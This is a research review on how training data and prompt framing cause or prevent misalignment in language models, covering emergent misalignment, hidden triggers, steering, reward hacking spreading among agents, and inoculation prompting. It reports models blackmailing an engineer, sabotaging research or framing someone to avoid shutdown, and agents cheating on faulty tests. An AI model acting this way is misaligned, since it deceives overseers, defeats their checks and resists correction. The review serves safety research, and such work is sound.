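Wang and colleagues got the same result without code, using incorrect advice on subjects from health to car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised one model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. A developer who trained a model to produce thousands of responses that accept a false premise, like "1988", would be using similar material, though nobody seems to have tested this.

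Developers also can't rely on reading the data to find the harmful part. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model produced sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make another model misaligned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that methods for estimating each example's influence can pick out the most harmful examples, but that the most harmful examples differ from model to model.

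### Misalignment that standard tests miss

Training on good examples seems to reverse misalignment quickly. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for just 35 steps of four examples each, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. Correct health advice lowered the rate to 0.5%. When they mixed good and bad examples from the start, misalignment appeared only once at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. However, the toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the examples were bad.

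Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that such models can still behave badly when a prompt resembles the bad training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. When the same questions had to be answered in a code-like template, a model trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time, and one trained on 90% did so 25.0% of the time. Training on up to 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code did not solve the problem either.

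They found the same pattern with recipes. In one training set, 20% of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Even the models that Betley and colleagues had trained on insecure code that users asked for were less safe than they had appeared. GPT-4.1 trained this way became misaligned when test prompts contained cues from the training data.

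The good examples made misaligned answers rarer and limited them to fewer situations. But they may also teach a model when to behave badly. A developer who fine-tunes on any bad material should therefore also test the model with unrelated questions written in the style and format of that material.

### Toxic text in pretraining

Li and colleagues found a case where bad data made a model easier to correct. They trained versions of Olmo, a small open model with 1 billion weights, from scratch. Every version saw the same amount of clean web text, and some also saw posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language. These posts made up as much as 25% of the training data. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts about various social groups.

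| Correction | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

As the model writes, steering shifts its internal activity away from a direction that represents toxicity. Without correction, the model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic than the one trained without them, but it was less toxic with each of the corrections.

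The proposed reason is that a model has to fit many concepts into a limited internal space, so their directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap, or entanglement, of concept i as:

E(i) = the largest |v(i) · v(j)| for any other concept j

Suppose the directions for toxicity and informal language each have length 1 and an overlap of 0.8. Removing one unit of toxicity then also removes 0.8 units of informality, which damages harmless text. If more examples of toxic text reduce the overlap to 0.3, the same correction does less damage. In a tiny artificial model, overlap fell as researchers added examples of a rare pattern. Probes also identified toxic text more accurately in the version of Olmo trained on the most 4chan posts.

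The results are consistent with this account. The 4chan model with weak steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering, and it predicted ordinary text better, with an average penalty of 2.65 compared with 2.88. Strong steering gave the 4chan model its toxicity score of 2.6 but raised its penalty to 3.23, making it considerably worse at predicting ordinary text.

Under steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and it rose again beyond that. Under strong steering, automated attacks succeeded slightly less often against the 4chan model (38.5% of 200 attacks) than against the clean model (46%), but a difference of that size could be due to chance. It is unclear whether the method works for larger models. It may also not work for false claims, because a false date for a battle looks just like a true one, whereas abusive language is usually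 recognisable from its wording.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Developers can also train models on good responses to difficult situations, and the content of those responses matters a great deal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses misbehavior by Anthropic's own models in fictional tests. The models sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to achieve a goal or avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases.

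The researchers first wrote about 10,000 similar situations and trained the model on responses that did not take the unethical option. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then produced new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. These responses explained why the unethical option was wrong, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%. With nearly three times as much text, it fell to about 1%.

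Training on cases that closely resembled the test did not reduce bad behaviour in separate automated audits covering many other situations. A developer who looked only at the test would have thought the model much safer than it was.

Training on a different dataset carried over better to other situations. In this dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice, so the assistant itself is never tempted to do wrong. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations again reduced the rate on the original test to about 1%, and the model also did better in the audits. The largest set of test-like cases had 85 million tokens. Almost all of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than before training.

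Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from examples that include reasons than from examples that show only actions. Their results support this for the original test, where adding reasons to test-like cases made a large difference. The evidence on the audits is less clear, because the advice conversations differed from the test-like cases in their situations as well as their reasoning. The rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways. Training on both stories about AI systems behaving well and documents about Anthropic's principles also helped, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. That fits the finding that stories about villains contribute to misaligned characters.

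### Agents that see a teammate cheat

Bad examples can also change a model's behaviour without training, if the model reads them while it works. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents, about 80% of which used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test.

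Many agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

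The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. In other experiments, most agents copied the cheat even though an automatic label marked it as rejected.

Vaid offers two explanations, which may both be right. An "accepted" label may act as permission, and a cheat also shows the agent a method that works. Permission clearly matters, because the same code had different effects under different labels. Even when they saw no cheat, 30 of 68 single agents cheated after being told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record and were not told this. The method must matter too, since so many agents copied code that the record marked as rejected. Marking code as rejected labels it unacceptable but leaves it there to copy, much as a disclaimer on a document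 left the false claim for a model to learn.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of them cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore disappeared when the conversation ended, as expected when the weights haven't changed.

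Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the next problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended on the task.

Warnings from honest teammates worked best before the system had approved a cheat. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82% copied one marked as accepted. In another experiment with unlabelled work, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when no teammate gave a warning. That number fell to 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

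Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. OpenAI models other than GPT-5.6 Luna also copied it, though some did so less often than Luna. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary use.

Real incidents are harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that used exploits suggested by other agents on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that read it may have been more inclined to misbehave from the start. Vaid's experiments avoided this problem by controlling what each agent saw. They did not test the simplest remedy, deleting a rejected cheat from the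 shared record before other agents can read it.

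## Inoculation prompting in model training

Deleting bad examples from training data stops a model from copying them, but it also removes whatever else those examples teach. For example, a programming answer that cheats on the tests can still show correct Python. Inoculation prompting keeps such examples and changes the request that comes before them.

Two teams developed the method separately and published it in October 2025. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) describes one experiment that started with answers that return the right output for one visible test without solving the problem. Before each problem, the team inserted an instruction to write code that passes this test and fails on every other input. They fine-tuned a model on these prompts with the original answers, then tested it on ordinary requests. It cheated less than a model trained on the same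 answers without the instruction.

Inoculation prompting trains a model on requests to cheat, each followed by an answer that cheats. Unlike psychological inoculation, it includes no warning or refutation.

### How much is left to learn

An appendix by Wichers and colleagues sketches why this might work. Let B be how often the model shows a trait before training, and I how often it does so before training when the instruction asks for the unwanted behaviour. D is how often the trait appears in the training data. Suppose training with the instruction continues until the model matches the data. The trait's rate with the instruction then changes by D − I. If a share k of that change carries over to requests without the instruction, the rate on ordinary requests after training is:

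A = B + k × (D − I)

Suppose 95% of the training examples contain cheating, and the instruction already makes the model cheat 90% of the time. Only 5 percentage points are left to learn. With k = 0.8, 4 of those points carry over to ordinary requests, where cheating rises from 5% to 9%. Without the instruction, it would rise by 90 points. The table adds two invented cases for a skill that the developer does want.

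| | B | I | D | After training with the instruction | After ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | 5% | 90% | 95% | 9% | 95% |
| Wanted skill, unaffected by the instruction | 20% | 20% | 80% | 68% | 80% |
| Wanted skill, also raised by the instruction | 20% | 70% | 80% | 28% | 80% |

In the bottom row, the instruction keeps the model from learning something useful. Wichers and colleagues produced both outcomes with GPT-4.1 mini. When the training answers were playful and brief, asking for brevity made the model almost as playful as ordinary training did, but it learned almost none of the brevity. When the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness stopped the model from learning empathy as well as playfulness, probably because playful answers also tend to be warm.

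They estimated k for eight traits under four combinations of data and instruction. The estimates were close to 1, and somewhat lower for large changes. All eight traits were about tone or style, such as optimism and brevity, so k could be quite different for cheating or lying.

The formula also suggests that a quick way to choose an instruction is to try several on the untrained model and keep the one that brings out the most bad behaviour. In four of five cases, the more bad behaviour an instruction brought out, the better it tended to protect the model, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. The exception was Qwen 2, a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. No instruction made it cheat before training, yet several protected it well. Because I was no higher than B, the formula can explain that protection only with a small k, which it doesn't predict.

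### Results on wanted and unwanted traits

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, each with data that taught something useful along with something bad.

| Wanted skill | Unwanted trait | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python | Code that passes only the visible test | More correct solutions and less cheating |
| Scoring restaurant reviews | High scores for any review that mentions ambiance | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
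| Finding greatest common divisors | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | Less agreement, usually with slightly lower accuracy |
| Writing persuasive replies on Reddit | Harassment | Four of five instructions reduced harassment, and persuasiveness rose slightly |

In the Python task, models trained with two of the four instructions solved more problems than before training, even though every training answer was a cheat. They had presumably learned the format and syntax. Using the instructions with data that lacked the bad behaviour did no significant harm on any of the four tasks, though the Reddit model became worse at following instructions in general.

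Small changes in wording mattered a great deal. Telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked far better than telling it to "respond as if" it was. Instructions to praise the user made the model praise users less, but it still agreed with their mistakes.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to separate two traits that always appeared together in the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the examples instead began with an instruction to capitalise, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

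Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, gave similar results, but they depended on the test prompt. After training with the Spanish instruction, it answered in capitalised English 75% of the time when the test prompt included a sentence requesting concise answers, but only 35% of the time without that sentence.

The researchers also tested the method on emergent misalignment, putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure code examples that cause it. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and it did about as well on two tests of knowledge as a model trained without the instruction. Although the instruction described malice in general, the model still learned to write insecure code, so a developer who wanted secure code would need a different remedy.

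Inoculation prompting can suppress wanted traits more than these results suggest. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on "evil" answers written in capitals, with the capitals serving as a harmless trait the model should learn. Alternating between three instructions cut the model's evil score from 91.9 to 31.5 out of 100, but also cut its use of capitals from 99.4% to 54.8%. A single fixed instruction prevented nearly all of the evil behavior but also blocked the capitals. The training applied the penalty to the prompt as well as the answer, which makes the method less selective.

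### What the model still learns

Training a model on thousands of requests to cheat gives it practice at cheating. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues checked, inoculation made the unwanted behaviour more common when a prompt asked for it. One of the two also became more willing to follow other kinds of harmful requests.

The trait can also return when nobody asks for it. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You are evil" easily brought misalignment back in the models trained on insecure code. "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" also did so to some degree. Dubiński and colleagues found similar triggers after inoculating against insecure code, obvious lies and a Hitler persona. Prompts that resembled the training instruction in structure could trigger misaligned answers even when they meant the opposite. Training on answers the model had written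 itself and including written reasoning in the examples each made this rarer, but neither eliminated it.

Inoculation also doesn't remove much of a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues further trained a model with an evil score of 34.3 on evil answers, with a fixed instruction in front. The score fell by only 8.7 points.

Developers use the method despite these limits. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported that in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, it reduced the misalignment that spreads from cheating by 75% to 90%. Given the findings on triggers, it is unclear how much of this reduction would remain in tests with prompts that resemble the training instruction.

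### Traits that an instruction cannot elicit

An instruction can't bring out a behaviour that the model refuses or doesn't know how to perform. In *Inoculation Adapters* (June 2026), Riché, Tan and colleagues replaced the instruction with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. They first trained one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, then froze it and trained a new adapter on the mixed data while the frozen one supplied the trait. Finally, they discarded the frozen adapter.

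They compared the two methods in three cases where instructions fail to elicit the trait:

- The model learned from French answers encoded in a letter-shifting cipher. The French was wanted and the cipher was not. No instruction could elicit a cipher that the model had never seen.
- The model learned from hate speech in capitals. Its safety training made it refuse the instruction to write hate speech.
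- A base model learned to agree with users' mistakes. It followed instructions too unreliably for one to help.

Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these three cases. The adapters at least partly suppressed the unwanted trait in all three. In the cipher case, the training data contained no ordinary French, yet the model learned to answer in French and did not reliably learn the cipher.

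The adapters also left fewer unexpected triggers. In three further set-ups, models trained with inoculation prompting showed the trait again when a prompt negated the inoculation instruction, copied its structure or reused its keywords. After training with the basic adapter, none of these prompts raised the trait above the original model's level. An automated search for other triggers also found none, but this is weaker evidence because the search was short.

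But the basic adapter preserves less of the wanted trait. Two versions that adjust its strength during training preserve more, but they suppress the unwanted trait less and allow some triggers to elicit it again. On average across nine set-ups, the adapters balanced preserving the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one better than inoculation prompting and three other methods did, but the confidence intervals are too wide to say by how much.

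### Adding clean examples

When every training example carries the inoculation instruction, the model never sees how to behave without it. In September 2026, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues addressed this problem in *Don't Inoculate Everything* with a method they call stratified inoculation. They assumed that a developer can identify only a few clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them to fill 25% of training. They put varied prompts before the clean examples, some neutral, some irrelevant and some the opposite of the inoculation instruction. All the other examples kept the instruction.

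Stratified inoculation was tested in six set-ups. In one, a model had to learn to add historical background to its answers without learning to give dangerous advice about extreme sports. The method reduced the unwanted trait on ordinary requests in all six set-ups, and on average it preserved more of the wanted trait than standard inoculation.

Bad examples mistakenly sorted as clean made the unwanted trait noticeably more common, while clean examples mistakenly given the instruction did little harm. A developer should therefore treat an example as clean only when fairly sure that it is.

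The model still misbehaved on request. Replacing up to half of the bad answers with clean ones in the training examples that included the instruction reduced the misbehavior roughly in proportion, so much of it remained. In another version, the instruction worked fully only with a password, which a developer could strip from users' messages.

Africa and Holmes extended that idea in November 2026 by using a token that users cannot type. They add the token to the model's vocabulary and teach the model its meaning from about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the trait and one without, while keeping the other weights fixed. The token then serves as the whole instruction in stratified inoculation, and the developer deletes it before release.

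The table gives their results for the Python task, showing how often each model cheated on new problems. These models are newer than those in the 2025 experiments.

| | No inoculation | Stratified inoculation | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, not asked to cheat | 96.3% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| Qwen, asked to (31.5% before training) | 96.1% | 75.6% | 29.7% |
| OLMo, not asked to cheat | 87.1% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
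| OLMo, asked to (40.1% before training) | 93.6% | 80.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemma, not asked to cheat | 98.5% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| Gemma, asked to (96.9% before training) | 97.5% | 80.1% | 73.7% |

Stratified inoculation removed nearly all the cheating on ordinary requests. But when asked to cheat, Qwen and OLMo did so about twice as often as before training, so they had clearly learned the trait. The new token removed that increase. Gemma already cheated almost every time it was asked to before training, so there was little increase for any method to prevent.

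The token hides the trait rather than deleting it, since the trait returned when Africa and Holmes put the token back. Attackers with access to the weights could also recover part of the trait in some models by searching for effective prompts. The method failed on two tasks, one of which was harassment. On the other, Qwen still endorsed 27.4% of users' wrong answers without being asked to agree, compared with 29.8% with no inoculation and 17.7% after stratified inoculation.

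Gradient routing, a rival method, stores what the model learns from bad examples in separate weights and then deletes those weights. It usually left less of the unwanted trait but could also remove much of the wanted one. On the extreme sports data, Gemma added historical background to 13% of its answers after gradient routing, versus 89% with the new token.

### Does framing decide what an example teaches?

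Both 2025 teams hold that the text around an example changes what a model learns from it. Tan and colleagues argue that if the instruction already makes a bad answer likely, the answer is less surprising, so there is little need for training to change the model's general behaviour. Grant and colleagues measured the average penalty on evil answers before training and found it was 3.70 with no instruction, 3.36 after a request for evil and 3.83 after a neutral instruction. Compared with no instruction, the request raised the typical probability of the next token by about 40%. Models trained with random or neutral prompts still learned 95% to 97% of the evil they would otherwise have learned.

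An experiment with invented characters supports the same idea. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that Alice answers in German and Bob in Spanish. They then trained it on German answers with "You are Alice" in front, and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, it answered in German as Bob too. The prompt kept the German from spreading to Bob only when the model had already learned that Alice answers in German. A version with capital letters worked less well.

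Surprise can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned a liking for owls from lists of numbers that seemed unrelated to owls. Instructions to love owls prevented this, and so did an instruction to hate them, but an instruction to love birds did not. Grant and colleagues also found that three alternating instructions protected a model much less than one fixed instruction. In a test with flattery, the model scored 41.1 with alternating instructions, 5.6 with a fixed one, and 94.1 with no protection. If all that mattered was how strongly an instruction brings out the trait, varying the wording should make less difference. The model may partly be associating the trait with one exact prompt, which would also explain why similar prompts bring it back.

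Mixing in clean examples seems to be a second way to protect a model. Africa and Holmes tried a new token without teaching the model what it meant. On sports and finance advice, the average danger score on ordinary requests was 0.152 with this token, 0.126 with an English instruction and 0.129 with the trained token. The label's meaning therefore mattered much less than in the experiments where every example carried the instruction. The model could learn when to show the trait by comparing labeled examples with clean ones, whatever the label meant.

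Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested the effect of framing most directly. They trained two sets of models on the same examples, repeated equally often, and changed only the prompts before the clean examples. Models trained with varied ordinary prompts showed less of the unwanted trait and more of the wanted one than models trained with the inoculation instruction. Framing therefore affects what models learn from these examples, at least when the data contain one wanted and one unwanted trait.

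This may also help explain why disclaimers failed to stop models from believing false documents, while an instruction to pretend often succeeded. A disclaimer is a comment on the claim, not an instruction to state it, and those documents came with no contrasting examples. Two experiments could test this explanation. Researchers could search for meaningless strings that lower the penalty on bad answers as much as a real instruction does, and add them to every training example. The strings should protect the model if low surprise is enough. Researchers could also repeat the disclaimer experiment but mix in unlabelled documents that state the truth, which should make the disclaimers start working if contrast is enough.
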